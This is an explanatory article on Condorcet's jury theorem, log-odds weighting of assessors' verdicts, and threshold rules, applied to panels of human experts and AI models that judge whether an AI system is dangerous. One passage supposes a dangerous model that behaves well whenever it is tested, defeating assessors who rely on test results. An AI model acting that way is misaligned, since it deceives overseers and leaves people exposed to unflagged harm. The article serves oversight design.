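# Weighted voting and threshold rules for combining expert judgements, and their use in AI oversight

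## The problem of combining verdicts, and Condorcet's theorem

Many decisions rest on the judgement of several people who have looked at the same question, such as twelve jurors at a trial or a committee of scientists who review a set of drug trials and advise a regulator. When the members disagree, the group needs a rule for combining their answers into one. The rule sets how much each member's answer counts and how much support an answer needs before the group acts on it. Mathematicians have studied both choices since the eighteenth century. The same choices now arise in AI oversight, where human experts and AI models judge whether a system is safe.

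Suppose a developer has trained a new AI model, and a panel of nine *assessors*, some of them human experts and the rest AI models, must say whether it is dangerous. Each assessor gives a *verdict* of "alert" or "no alert". The new model is either dangerous or not, so one of these verdicts is correct, but nobody knows which at the time of the vote. The truth may come out a year after release, or it may never come out, for instance if the developer shelves the model because the panel raised an alert.

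Each verdict has a *weight*, and the panel raises an alert if the weights of the "alert" verdicts add up to at least a set *threshold*. If there are nine assessors and each verdict has a weight of one, a threshold of five gives ordinary majority voting, while a threshold of nine lets any single assessor block an alert. Whatever the threshold, the panel can fail to raise an alert about a dangerous system (a *miss*) or raise one about a safe system (a *false alarm*).

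An assessor's *competence* is the probability that the assessor's verdict is correct. *Accord* (2026), a design for settling disputes on the Solana blockchain with panels of jurors, distinguishes competence from honesty: an honest juror votes for what they believe instead of taking a bribe, while competence concerns whether the belief is true. Competence is an average over cases, so a high value can hide consistent failure on one kind of case. If nine models in ten are safe, an assessor who never raises an alert has a competence of 0.9 but misses every dangerous model.

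### Judgement and preference

The panel's verdicts can be right or wrong, because the AI model is dangerous or safe whatever the panel thinks of it. A vote among colleagues on where to have lunch is different, since each vote only expresses a preference and the count settles whose preference prevails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats this distinction as the key condition for the whole field. A decision must be capable of being correct or incorrect, and the fact that makes it so must not depend on who votes, how they discuss the matter or how the votes are counted. Condorcet's theorem and the later results on weights and thresholds concern only judgements of this kind.

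The Marquis de Condorcet (1743–1794), the French mathematician and philosopher who founded the subject, made much the same distinction. In a passage that *Condorcet, la démocratie et les lumières* reproduces, he wrote that early societies adopted majority rule to keep the peace, not to avoid error. Force lay with the greater number, so authority had to lie there too. He thought that in his own day, those who controlled public force had an interest in using it only for decisions that conformed to the truth.

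Condorcet treated elections as matters of judgement. According to Swetz and Barnett in *Mathematical Treasures*, he took voters to be giving an honest but possibly mistaken opinion of which candidate or law would best serve the common good. Many people have disagreed, including Duncan Black, who rediscovered Condorcet's work in 1958 and dismissed the idea that elections have an independent standard of correctness. Siscoe (2022), in *Marquis de Condorcet’s Jury Theorem and Democracy*, partly defends the idea by arguing that although no candidate is "correct" in the way that a guilty verdict can be, one candidate may still be better than another, and voters can be right or wrong about that.

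An AI panel avoids most, but not all, of this dispute. Whether a model can walk an untrained person through making a pathogen is a question of fact. How much help of that kind a society should tolerate is a question of value, and "is this model dangerous?" combines the two. Two assessors might agree on every fact about the model and still disagree on the verdict because one tolerates more risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that in politics, ambiguous questions are often a bigger problem than missing facts, and the same is probably true of AI oversight. The remedy is to specify the capability or harm, and how much of it counts as dangerous, before the vote, and to put only the factual question to the panel. Moral questions may also have correct answers, which is controversial, but the mathematics does not depend on this. The standard can be one that people have constructed,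 as long as it exists before the panel decides.

### The theorem

Condorcet published his *Essay on the Application of Analysis to the Probability of Majority Decisions* in 1785. Its 495 pages deal with many voting arrangements, and the simplest of them gave rise to what political scientists since the 1970s have called Condorcet's jury theorem. In modern form it has three assumptions:

- All the assessors answer the same yes-or-no question, and one of the two answers is correct.
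- Their verdicts are independent. Learning that one assessor got the case wrong tells you nothing about whether the next one did.
- Every assessor has the same competence *p*, and *p* is greater than one half.

Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is correct rises as the panel grows (through odd sizes, so that ties cannot occur) and approaches 1 as the size increases without limit.

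The name "jury theorem" is a little misleading. Siscoe points out that jurors in American criminal trials confer with each other and must reach a unanimous verdict, whereas the theorem assumes independent votes and majority rule.

For a panel of *n* assessors, the probability of a correct majority is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Here *k* is the number of assessors who are right. The term $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$ is the probability that one particular set of *k* assessors is right and the rest are wrong. We can multiply the probabilities because the verdicts are independent. The binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{k}$ counts how many such sets there are. The sum runs over every *k* large enough to make a majority.

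Siscoe works through the case of three assessors with competence 0.6. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6%. Exactly two are right with probability 43.2%, because this can happen in three ways, each with probability 14.4%. The majority is therefore right with probability 64.8%, against 60% for one assessor. In the panel of nine, by the same method, exactly five are right with probability 25.1%, six with 25.1%, seven with 16.1%, eight with 6.0% and all nine with 1.0%, so the majority is right with probability 73.3%.

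| Assessors | Competence 0.4 | Competence 0.6 | Competence 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 35.2% | 64.8% | 89.6% |
| 9 | 26.7% | 73.3% | 98.0% |
| 25 | 15.4% | 84.6% | 99.96% |

The columns for 0.6 and 0.8 differ widely. A majority vote of twenty-five assessors with competence 0.6 is wrong in about one case in six or seven, compared with about one in 2,700 for twenty-five assessors with competence 0.8. On average 15 of the weaker group are right, only two more than the 13 needed for a majority, so chance often leaves them short. The stronger group averages 20, and chance very seldom brings that below 13. It takes seventeen independent assessors with competence 0.6 to match a single assessor with competence 0.8, which matters to an organiser choosing between recruiting more assessors and giving the present ones better evidence.

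These figures describe the panel before it votes. Once the verdicts are in, the count itself carries information, and Condorcet gave a separate formula for that situation. If both answers were equally likely at the outset, and the panel splits *a* to *b*, the odds that the larger side is right are

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{a-b}$$

The probability that the majority is right depends only on its margin. If each assessor has competence 0.6, a 5–4 majority has a 60% chance of being right, the same as a single assessor. A 13–12 majority among twenty-five assessors also has a 60% chance, while a unanimous panel of nine has a 97.5% chance. The panel's 73% reliability is therefore an average over its verdicts, and can be far from the probability that it is right about a particular alert.

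### Why size helps, and when it hurts

Summing binomial terms shows that larger panels do better, but the proof in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) better explains why. It compares a panel of *n* with a panel of *n* + 2, as Condorcet did. The two new members can change the outcome only if the existing panel splits by a single vote. They then correct a wrong decision if both are right, or overturn a right one if both are wrong.

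Take three assessors with competence 0.6 and add two more. The original three are wrong by one vote 28.8% of the time, and both newcomers are right 36% of the time, so the enlargement rescues 10.4% of cases. The three are right by one vote 43.2% of the time, and both newcomers are wrong 16% of the time, so it spoils 6.9%. Accuracy rises by the difference, from 64.8% to 68.3%. In general the change is

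$$P_{n+2}-P_n=\binom{n}{(n-1)/2}\,\bigl[p(1-p)\bigr]^{(n+1)/2}\,(2p-1)$$

The first two factors are positive unless the assessors are always right or always wrong, so the last factor determines whether enlarging the panel helps. If *p* is above one half, each enlargement makes the panel more accurate, but by less than the one before. If *p* is exactly one half, the panel is right half the time at any size. If *p* is below one half, each enlargement makes the panel less accurate.

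The column for competence 0.4 mirrors the column for 0.6. One assessor is right 40% of the time, but a majority of twenty-five is right only 15.4% of the time, so the best panel has one member, as Weisstein notes in *Condorcet's Jury Theorem*. Majority rule amplifies a tendency to be wrong as much as a tendency to be right.

A trained expert can easily do worse than a coin toss on a particular class of cases, though doing so over all cases would be surprising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of trials in which the witnesses seem honest but are lying. Jurors who are generally good at their task will mostly get those trials wrong. An AI panel faces a similar problem with a dangerous model that behaves well whenever someone tests it. Assessors who rely on the test results could have a competence of 0.8 across all models but 0.2 on models of this sort, where a larger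 panel would miss the danger more often than a small one.

Very specific claims cause a related problem. Even when the evidence makes it easy to tell that global temperature will rise, almost nobody may be able to tell that it will rise by 2.3 degrees. If the 2.3-degree claim is true, most members of a climate panel will reject it, even though they would correctly reject nearly every other claim that precise. A panel judging whether an AI model has one very specific flaw faces the same difficulty.

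### What the theorem leaves open

Condorcet's theorem holds the voting rule fixed and varies the size of the panel. Someone designing a panel usually has a fixed set of assessors and must choose the rule. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that no rule makes fewer errors than simple majority if the assessors are independent and equally competent and the two answers are equally likely beforehand. Real panels depart from these conditions in several ways that the theorem does not cover.

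Assessors differ in ability. If a panel has one assessor with competence 0.9 and two with competence 0.6, the majority is right 79.2% of the time, which is worse than letting the best assessor decide alone. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes the general pattern: adding much weaker members can lower a panel's accuracy more than the increase in size raises it, although the majority still often beats its average member. Condorcet himself remarked that a very numerous assembly cannot consist of very enlightened men. An organiser can give weaker assessors less weight instead of leaving them out. If the assessors judge independently, the ideal weight for an assessor with competence *p* is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*).

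Some errors do more harm than others, but the binomial formula counts a miss and a false alarm equally as wrong answers. A regulator who fears a catastrophe more than a needless delay might prefer a threshold of three out of nine to a threshold of five, even if it produces more wrong answers overall.

Assessors also share errors. Those who read the same misleading test report tend to be wrong on the same cases, so twenty-five of them may provide only as much information as a handful of independent assessors. This is the main reason not to believe the 99.96% in the table, and why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the idea of an infallible large group "untenable".

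Finally, the organiser usually doesn't know the value of *p*. Everything above depends on whether it is above or below one half, which can be hard to establish for questions whose answers arrive late or never. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) examines how likely the theorem's conclusion is before there is any evidence about the voters. If competences are drawn at random from a distribution that favours neither competence nor incompetence, the probability that a majority becomes infallible as the group grows is zero. That assumption is harsh for a panel of specialists, who were presumably chosen because they know the subject. But the result puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the assessors are better than chance. For an AI panel, that means showing it on dangerous models as well as on the safe ones that make up most of the cases.

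## How much each assessor's verdict should count

If an organiser knows that some assessors judge better than others, the better assessors' verdicts should carry more weight, but how much more is not obvious. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) works out the answer for groups whose members share a goal but differ in their ability to see how to reach it, such as a firm's heads of production, marketing and personnel. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) reaches the same answer independently. Shapley and Grofman later learned that engineers had known the mathematics since at least 1961 as a theorem about automata and pattern recognition. In machine learning it is called "naive Bayes".

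### Deriving the weights

The derivation needs four assumptions:

- Before the vote, the model is as likely to be dangerous as safe.
- A miss and a false alarm are equally bad.
- The organiser knows each assessor's competence, and it is the same on dangerous models as on safe ones.
- The verdicts are independent once the truth is fixed, that is, among dangerous models and among safe models taken separately.

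Suppose the votes are in. Let *A* be the set of assessors who said "alert" and *B* the set who said "no alert", and let $p_i$ be the competence of assessor *i*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the odds that the model is dangerous:

$$\frac{P(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{verdicts})}{P(\text{safe}\mid\text{verdicts})}=\frac{P(\text{dangerous})}{P(\text{safe})}\times\frac{P(\text{verdicts}\mid\text{dangerous})}{P(\text{verdicts}\mid\text{safe})}$$

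The first fraction on the right is 1, because both answers were equally likely at the outset. That leaves the second. If the model is dangerous, everyone in *A* is right and everyone in *B* is wrong. Independence lets us multiply their probabilities:

$$P(\text{verdicts}\mid\text{dangerous})=\prod_{i\in A}p_i\prod_{i\in B}(1-p_i)$$

If the model is safe, everyone in *A* is wrong and everyone in *B* is right:

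$$P(\text{verdicts}\mid\text{safe})=\prod_{i\in A}(1-p_i)\prod_{i\in B}p_i$$

Dividing the first by the second gives

$$\frac{P(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{verdicts})}{P(\text{safe}\mid\text{verdicts})}=\prod_{i\in A}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\Bigg/\prod_{i\in B}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Each "alert" multiplies the odds of danger by that assessor's own odds of being right, and each "no alert" divides by them. Since the two kinds of error are equally bad, the panel should raise an alert when the result exceeds 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the condition becomes

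$$\sum_{i\in A}w_i>\sum_{i\in B}w_i,\qquad w_i=\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

The weight of a verdict is the log-odds of the assessor's competence, and a side wins if its combined weight passes a threshold of half the total. If one kind of error is worse than the other, or one answer is more likely from the start, the threshold changes but the weights stay the same.

Under these assumptions, no other rule makes fewer errors than the log-odds rule. Five assessors can return 32 different patterns of verdicts, and a voting rule assigns an answer to each pattern. The log-odds rule always assigns the more probable answer. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) derives the same weights for panels of language models and proves that they are optimal among all ways of combining the verdicts, not only among weighted votes.

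The weights grow faster than competence does. Competences of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99 earn weights of 0.41, 1.39, 2.20 and 4.60. An assessor with competence 0.9 is right only one and a half times as often as one with competence 0.6, but gets more than five times the weight, because the odds of being right are 9 to 1 instead of 1.5 to 1. (Another base for the logarithm would rescale all the weights equally and change no decision.)

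If one side outweighs the other by *L*, the probability that it is right is $1/(1+e^{-L})$. When all the assessors are equally competent, this is Condorcet's formula for the probability that a majority of a given margin is right.

### A panel of five

*Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) reports that Shapley originally derived the theorem because of an example from Grofman. In the example, a panel has two strong assessors with competence 0.9 and three weak ones with competence 0.6. A simple majority of all five is right 87.7% of the time, compared with 90% for a strong assessor alone. With log-odds weights, the panel is right 92.7% of the time, which is better than any of its members.

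The two strong assessors have weights of 2.20 each, or 4.39 together. The three weak ones have 0.41 each, or 1.22 together. If the strong pair agree, the weak three can't outvote them. If the strong pair split, their weights cancel and the majority of the weak three decides. The table breaks down each method's accuracy by how the strong pair vote.

| Strong pair | How often | Best assessor alone is right | Simple majority is right | Weighted panel is right |
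|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 100% | 93.6% | 100% |
| Split | 18% | 50% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 0% | 21.6% | 0% |
| All cases | 100% | 90.0% | 87.7% | 92.7% |

The whole gain over the best assessor comes from the 18% of cases in which the two strong assessors disagree. In those cases, following one of them is right half the time, whereas a majority of three assessors with competence 0.6 is right 64.8% of the time. A gain of 14.8 percentage points in 18% of cases raises overall accuracy by 2.7 percentage points.

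Simple majority does equally well when the strong pair disagree, but it loses 5.2 points when they are both right and all three weak assessors are wrong. It gains back only 0.2 points in the reverse case. Suppose the strong pair say "alert" and the other three say "no alert". The odds of danger are 9 × 9 divided by 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 24 to 1, yet simple majority would not raise an alert.

Weights proportional to competence fail when the two strong assessors disagree with the three weak ones. The strong pair's weights would total 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 and the weak three's 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8, so the panel would tie even though the evidence favours the pair's verdict by 24 to 1.

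The weights don't have to be precise, though, because the decision depends only on which groups of assessors can outvote which others. Weights of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 produce the same decision as the log-odds weights for every pattern of verdicts. So do several other sets that Shapley and Grofman list, including the lopsided 0.32, 0.20, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.15. With the strong pair at 0.9, the same rule remains best as long as the weak three share a competence between 0.5 and about 0.81. Above that, the three together outweigh the pair, and simple majority becomes the best rule.

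### When to follow one assessor and when to count heads

*Ranking of Weighted Majority Rules* (Berend, Chernyavsky and Sapir, 2008) describes two of the possible rules as extremes. The *expert rule* follows only the most competent assessor, while simple majority counts everyone equally. Both are special cases of the log-odds rule.

The expert rule is best when the top assessor's weight exceeds the combined weight of all the others, because no coalition can then outvote that assessor. This happens in a panel of three with competences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, where the top assessor's weight is 2.20 and the other two have a combined weight of 0.81. An assessor with competence 0.9 outweighs up to five colleagues with competence 0.6, so at least six must agree to outvote that assessor. With only two assessors, the better one always decides, and *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) shows that the weighted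 vote is therefore exactly as accurate as that assessor. Ai and colleagues prove that the weighted vote is strictly more accurate than its best member in every panel where the top assessor does not outweigh the rest.

For an odd-sized panel, simple majority is the best rule when the weakest assessors who could form a majority together outweigh everyone else. In a panel of nine, the five weakest must outweigh the four strongest. This is always true when all the assessors are equally competent. Ai and colleagues apply this result to the common practice of asking one language model the same question several times. If the answers are independent, weighting them differently does not improve the combined verdict.

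A small change in one assessor's competence can change the best rule from letting one assessor decide alone to simple majority. Shapley and Grofman give the example of three assessors with competences 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. Their weights are 0.20, 0.41 and 0.85, so the third outweighs the other two combined and should decide alone. If the first assessor's competence rises to 0.65, that assessor's weight rises to 0.62. Any two assessors then outweigh the remaining one, and simple majority is best. Choosing the wrong rule near the switch loses little accuracy, because at the switch, when the first assessor's competence is about 0.609, both rules are right exactly 70% of the time.

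Most panels fall between the extremes. A panel of five assessors has only seven different rules to choose from. *Range of Asymptotic Behaviour of the Optimality Probability* (Berend and Sapir, 2006) reports a simulation in which Nitzan and Paroush drew competences at random between 0.5 and 1 and recorded how often each rule was best.

| Weights, strongest assessor first | What the rule amounts to | How often it is best |
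|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Follow the strongest | 19.9% |
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Follow the strongest unless all four others disagree | 10.7% |
| 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 | Follow the strongest unless the next three all disagree | 22.9% |
| 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | The strongest needs one of the next two, or both of the weakest | 19.4% |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | Majority of the top three | 17.5% |
| 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | The top two decide, and the others break ties | 7.4% |
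| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Simple majority | 2.2% |

The number of rules grows quickly, to 21 for six assessors and 172,958 for nine.

Berend and Sapir warn that figures such as the 2.2% do not show one rule to be better than another overall. A rule no longer counts as best if it gives the less probable answer for even one pattern of verdicts, however rare the pattern and however small the difference in probability. For example, simple majority is not the best rule for a panel of nine in which five assessors have competence 0.70 and four have 0.75, because the four stronger assessors should narrowly prevail when they all oppose the other five. But correcting that one pattern raises the panel's accuracy by only about 0.01 percentage points. In the panel of five above, by contrast, log-odds weights raised accuracy by five percentage points over simple majority, because competences ranged from 0.6 to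 0.9. An organiser who expects the assessors to be about equally good therefore has little reason to use weights.

### Zero and negative weights

An assessor with competence 0.5 has odds of 1 to 1 and a weight of ln 1 = 0. That assessor says "alert" equally often about dangerous and safe models, so the verdict leaves the odds of danger unchanged. Simple majority still counts the verdict in full, which adds noise. A competence of 0.5 gives zero weight only when there are two possible answers. For questions with *K* answers, Ai and colleagues derive a weight of ln((*K* − 1)*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is zero when *p* is 1/*K*, the accuracy of a random guess.

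An assessor whose competence is below 0.5 gets a negative weight. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* notes that this amounts to reversing the vote. An assessor with competence 0.3 gets −0.85, the exact opposite of the weight for 0.7, so an "alert" from this assessor is evidence that the model is safe, and it is as informative as a verdict from an assessor with competence 0.7. Ai and colleagues suggest leaving such assessors out instead, which loses the information in their verdicts. This is probably wiser for an oversight panel, because a regulator would find it hard to explain why an expert's warning had counted as a reason not to act, and because a low score may come from a short track record instead of a real tendency to err.

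A single competence figure can also hide a worthless assessor. Someone who never raises an alert, and has a competence of 0.9 only because nine models in ten are safe, would get a weight of 2.20. But the formula doesn't apply here, because it assumes that an assessor is equally competent on dangerous and safe models. Kontorovich and Avital (2024), in *Sharp bounds on aggregate expert error*, treat the general case. Let *s* be the probability that an assessor says "alert" about a dangerous model and *c* the probability that the assessor says "no alert" about a safe one. The two verdicts then need different weights:

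$$w_{\text{alert}}=\ln\frac{s}{1-c},\qquad w_{\text{no alert}}=\ln\frac{c}{1-s}$$

For the assessor who never raises an alert, *s* is 0 and *c* is 1, so a "no alert" weighs ln(1/1) = 0, as it should. A more realistic assessor might catch 60% of dangerous models and clear 95% of safe ones. An "alert" from that assessor weighs 2.48 and a "no alert" only 0.87. A panel that uses one weight for both verdicts undervalues alerts from assessors who rarely give false alarms but often overlook problems.

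### Why a weight does not depend on the rest of the panel

Under the log-odds formula, an assessor's weight depends only on that assessor's competence, not on the competence of the others or the size of the panel. Shapley and Grofman found this "quite counterintuitive", since one might expect a mediocre assessor to deserve less weight when the others are more competent.

Grofman and colleagues connect the result to a property of Bayes' rule, that the order in which evidence arrives does not matter. The chair of the panel of five could open the verdicts one at a time, starting with the odds of danger at 1 to 1. An "alert" from a strong assessor raises the odds to 9 to 1, and a second raises them to 81 to 1. Three weak assessors then say "no alert", and each divides the odds by 1.5, leaving 24 to 1. The result would be the same in any order, because each verdict multiplies or divides the odds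 by a fixed factor.

An assessor's influence depends on who else is on the panel, even though their weight does not. An assessor with competence 0.6 has a weight of 0.41 in every panel, but can never affect the result alongside colleagues with competences 0.9 and 0.6. In the panel of five, the same assessor helps to settle the splits. An organiser can therefore assign each assessor a weight once and keep it as people join and leave, without deciding again how much influence each person should have.

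All this assumes that verdicts are independent once the truth is fixed, which rules out a tendency for assessors to be wrong together. Assessors can still agree for reasons other than coincidence, as Sevüktekin and Singer (2023) point out in *Unsupervised Opinion Aggregation*. Good assessors agree often because they are all tracking the same fact. For example, two independent assessors with competence 0.9 give the same verdict in 82% of cases.

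Suppose the second strong assessor in the panel of five copies the first. Both have a competence of 0.9, so the formula still gives each a weight of 2.20. But the copy adds no information, so its proper weight is zero whenever the original is on the panel. If the pair say "alert" and the other three disagree, the odds of danger are 2.7 to 1 (a probability of 73%), not 24 to 1 (96%). Because the pair never split, the weak assessors never break a tie, and the panel's accuracy falls from 92.7% to 90%.

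Choosing the members of a panel also depends on whether their errors are independent. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* that if language models make independent errors, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate models. But real models, especially those from the same family, often make the same mistakes. On one medical question in the paper's data, a panel of models with an average accuracy of 81% gave the wrong answer, while a more varied panel averaging 72% got it right.

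### How often the weighted panel is wrong

For the panel of five, the error rate of 7.3% comes from adding up the probabilities of the patterns in which the heavier side is wrong. The number of patterns doubles with each new assessor and passes a billion at thirty, so for a large panel with varied competences a formula that limits the error is useful. Berend and Kontorovich (2014), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, proved that if the verdicts are independent, the two answers are equally likely and the organiser knows the competences, then

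$$P(\text{error})\le e^{-\Phi/2},\qquad \Phi=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(p_i-\tfrac12\right)\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

They call Φ (the Greek letter phi) the *committee potential*. Each term in the sum multiplies an assessor's weight by their competence minus one half. The panel is wrong when the assessors who are right hold half the total weight or less, and Φ is how far their weight exceeds half on average.

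Each strong assessor in the panel of five contributes 0.4 × 2.20 = 0.88 to the potential, and each weak one 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.04. The total is 1.88, so the bound is $e^{-0.94}$, or 39%, more than five times the true error. Berend and Kontorovich also considered Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for sums of independent quantities, which gives a bound of 50% here. It works badly when one assessor is far better than the rest, so they used a sharper inequality that accounts for each assessor's competence.

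Tighter bounds are now available. Kontorovich and Avital give one, which earlier authors had found for this symmetric case, that is easy to compute by hand:

$$P(\text{error})\le\frac12\prod_{i=1}^{n}2\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

An assessor with competence 0.9 multiplies this upper bound on the error by 0.6, while an assessor with competence 0.6 multiplies it by 0.98, which barely lowers it. For the panel of five, the upper bound is 16.9% and the lower bound is 3.4%, so we know the error to within a factor of five without calculating over all 32 patterns of verdicts.

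Berend and Kontorovich prove that a growing panel's error approaches zero only if its committee potential, Φ, grows without limit. Adding assessors may not be enough if each new one is closer to guessing than the last, because their contributions to Φ may shrink so fast that the total levels off.

Both bounds give cautious estimates of the panel size needed. Suppose an organiser wants a panel to err at most 1% of the time and can recruit independent assessors with competence 0.8. The Berend–Kontorovich bound gives a panel of 23 and the tighter bound a panel of 18, although 13 assessors would be enough.

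## How many votes should be enough to act

In the panel of five, the threshold was half the total weight because danger and safety were equally likely beforehand and a miss was as bad as a false alarm. An oversight panel can rarely assume either. Most of the models it sees will probably be safe, and a miss may do far more harm than a false alarm. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, worked out how to set the threshold in such cases. They regard equal costs as the exception. A criminal jury, for instance, may think it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one.

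### Deriving the threshold

Let π be the *base rate* of danger, meaning the share of dangerous models among those that come before the panel. Let $C_m$ be the cost of a miss and $C_f$ the cost of a false alarm. Once the verdicts are in, the panel can compare the expected cost of its two options. Staying silent costs $C_m$ if the model is dangerous, and an alert costs $C_f$ if it is safe. An alert is therefore the cheaper option when

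$$\frac{P(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{verdicts})}{P(\text{safe}\mid\text{verdicts})}\times\frac{C_m}{C_f}>1$$

The first fraction is the odds of danger. Under Bayes' rule these start at π/(1 − π), and each verdict then multiplies or divides them by the assessor's own odds of being right. Write $x_i=+1$ if assessor *i* says "alert" and $x_i=-1$ if the verdict is "no alert". Taking logarithms, the panel should raise an alert when

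$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i x_i+\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}+\ln\frac{C_m}{C_f}>0$$

The first term is the weighted vote. The second is negative if danger is rarer than safety, which raises the number of votes needed to act. The third is positive if a miss is worse than a false alarm, which lowers that number. If safe models outnumber dangerous ones nine to one and a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the last two terms cancel and the threshold returns to half the total weight.

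The loss from a miss or a false alarm is how much worse the outcome is than it would have been with the right decision in the same circumstances. For a miss, this is the harm that an alert would have prevented, which may be much less than all the harm the model does. If developers usually ignore alerts, a miss is only slightly worse than an alert would have been.

When all *n* assessors have the same weight *w*, the rule reduces to a count. The number of "alert" verdicts must exceed

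$$\frac n2-\frac{1}{2w}\left(\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}+\ln\frac{C_m}{C_f}\right)$$

### Nine assessors and a 10% base rate

Suppose nine independent assessors each have competence 0.8 and one model in ten is dangerous. Each verdict has weight ln 4 = 1.39, and the prior log-odds of danger are ln(1/9) = −2.20. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the number of alerts must exceed 4.5 + 0.79 = 5.29, so the threshold is 6. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the number must exceed 4.21 and the threshold is 5. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the number must exceed 2.80 and the threshold is 3.

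If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, a bare majority is not enough to act on, because dangerous models are rare. The odds of danger start at 1 to 9, and a 5–4 vote for an alert multiplies them by only 4, which leaves a 31% chance that the model is dangerous. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the panel should act on any probability above 1 in 21, so a 5–4 vote is enough. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 in 1,001, and three alerts out of nine are enough because they leave a probability of 1 in 577.

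| Votes needed for an alert | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged | Best if a miss costs this many times a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005% | 86.6% | 147,000 to 2.4 million |
| 2 | 0.002% | 56.4% | 9,200 to 147,000 |
| 3 | 0.03% | 26.2% | 576 to 9,200 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 8.6% | 36 to 576 |
| 5 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.25 to 36 |
| 6 | 8.6% | 0.3% | 0.14 to 2.25 |
| 7 | 26.2% | 0.03% | 0.009 to 0.14 |
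| 8 | 56.4% | 0.002% | 0.0005 to 0.009 |
| 9 | 86.6% | 0.00005% | 0.00003 to 0.0005 |

If 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, a threshold of 6 votes produces about nine misses and three false alarms. A threshold of 5 produces two misses and 18 false alarms. With a threshold of 3, the panel would miss about one dangerous model in 3,200, but it would flag 236 safe models along with the 100 dangerous ones. A regulator who chose that threshold would need enough staff to investigate 336 alerts, 70% of them false.

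The ranges in the last column are wide because changing one verdict from "no alert" to "alert" multiplies the odds of danger by 4 × 4 = 16. The cost ratio must therefore change sixteenfold to move the threshold by one vote. People who disagree about whether a miss is 50 or 500 times as bad as a false alarm can still agree on the threshold. An error in the base rate also has little effect. If only 1% of models were dangerous instead of 10%, the three thresholds would be 7, 6 and 4.

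That tolerance depends on good assessors. If competence is only 0.6, changing one verdict multiplies the odds by just 2.25. The threshold is then 8 at equal costs and 4 if a miss costs 20 times as much. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much, the panel should raise an alert even when all nine say "no alert", because their unanimous verdict still leaves a 1 in 347 chance of danger. Nitzan and Paroush prove more generally that a decision-maker should ignore the panel if the base rate and the costs together outweigh the combined weight of all its members. Such a panel needs better evidence or more assessors, because no choice of threshold can make its votes useful.

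The formula also counts against rules stated as a fixed fraction, such as two thirds. The base rate and the costs shift the threshold away from half by a fixed number of votes, whatever the size of the panel. For nine assessors with competence 0.8 and equal costs, two thirds happens to be right. For 99 such assessors the best threshold is 51, not 66, and even a thousandfold cost ratio only lowers it to 48. (This assumes independent errors.)

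Some regulators will refuse to say how much worse a missed catastrophe is than a false alarm. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes the *Neyman–Pearson rule*, which engineers use when they don't know the base rate or how bad each kind of error is. They fix the highest false-alarm rate they can accept and then catch as much danger as possible within it. A regulator who accepts false alarms on up to 5% of safe models would need five votes from the panel of nine, and one who accepts 10% would need four. Choosing a limit still implies a judgement about how bad a miss is. With a 10% base rate, four votes make sense only if a miss is between 36 and 576 times as bad as a false alarm.

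### Assessors who err more in one direction

The nine assessors above are equally competent on dangerous and safe models, but many real assessors are not. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, give the example of a doctor who relies on a test that over-diagnoses a condition, and so does well with patients who have it and badly with healthy ones. An assessor who treats every odd test result as a warning sign similarly does well on dangerous models and badly on safe ones.

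The remedy is again to weigh the two verdicts separately, using each assessor's chance *s* of catching a dangerous model and chance *c* of clearing a safe one. The panel should raise an alert when

$$\sum_{\text{alert}}\ln\frac{s_i}{1-c_i}-\sum_{\text{no alert}}\ln\frac{c_i}{1-s_i}+\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}+\ln\frac{C_m}{C_f}>0$$

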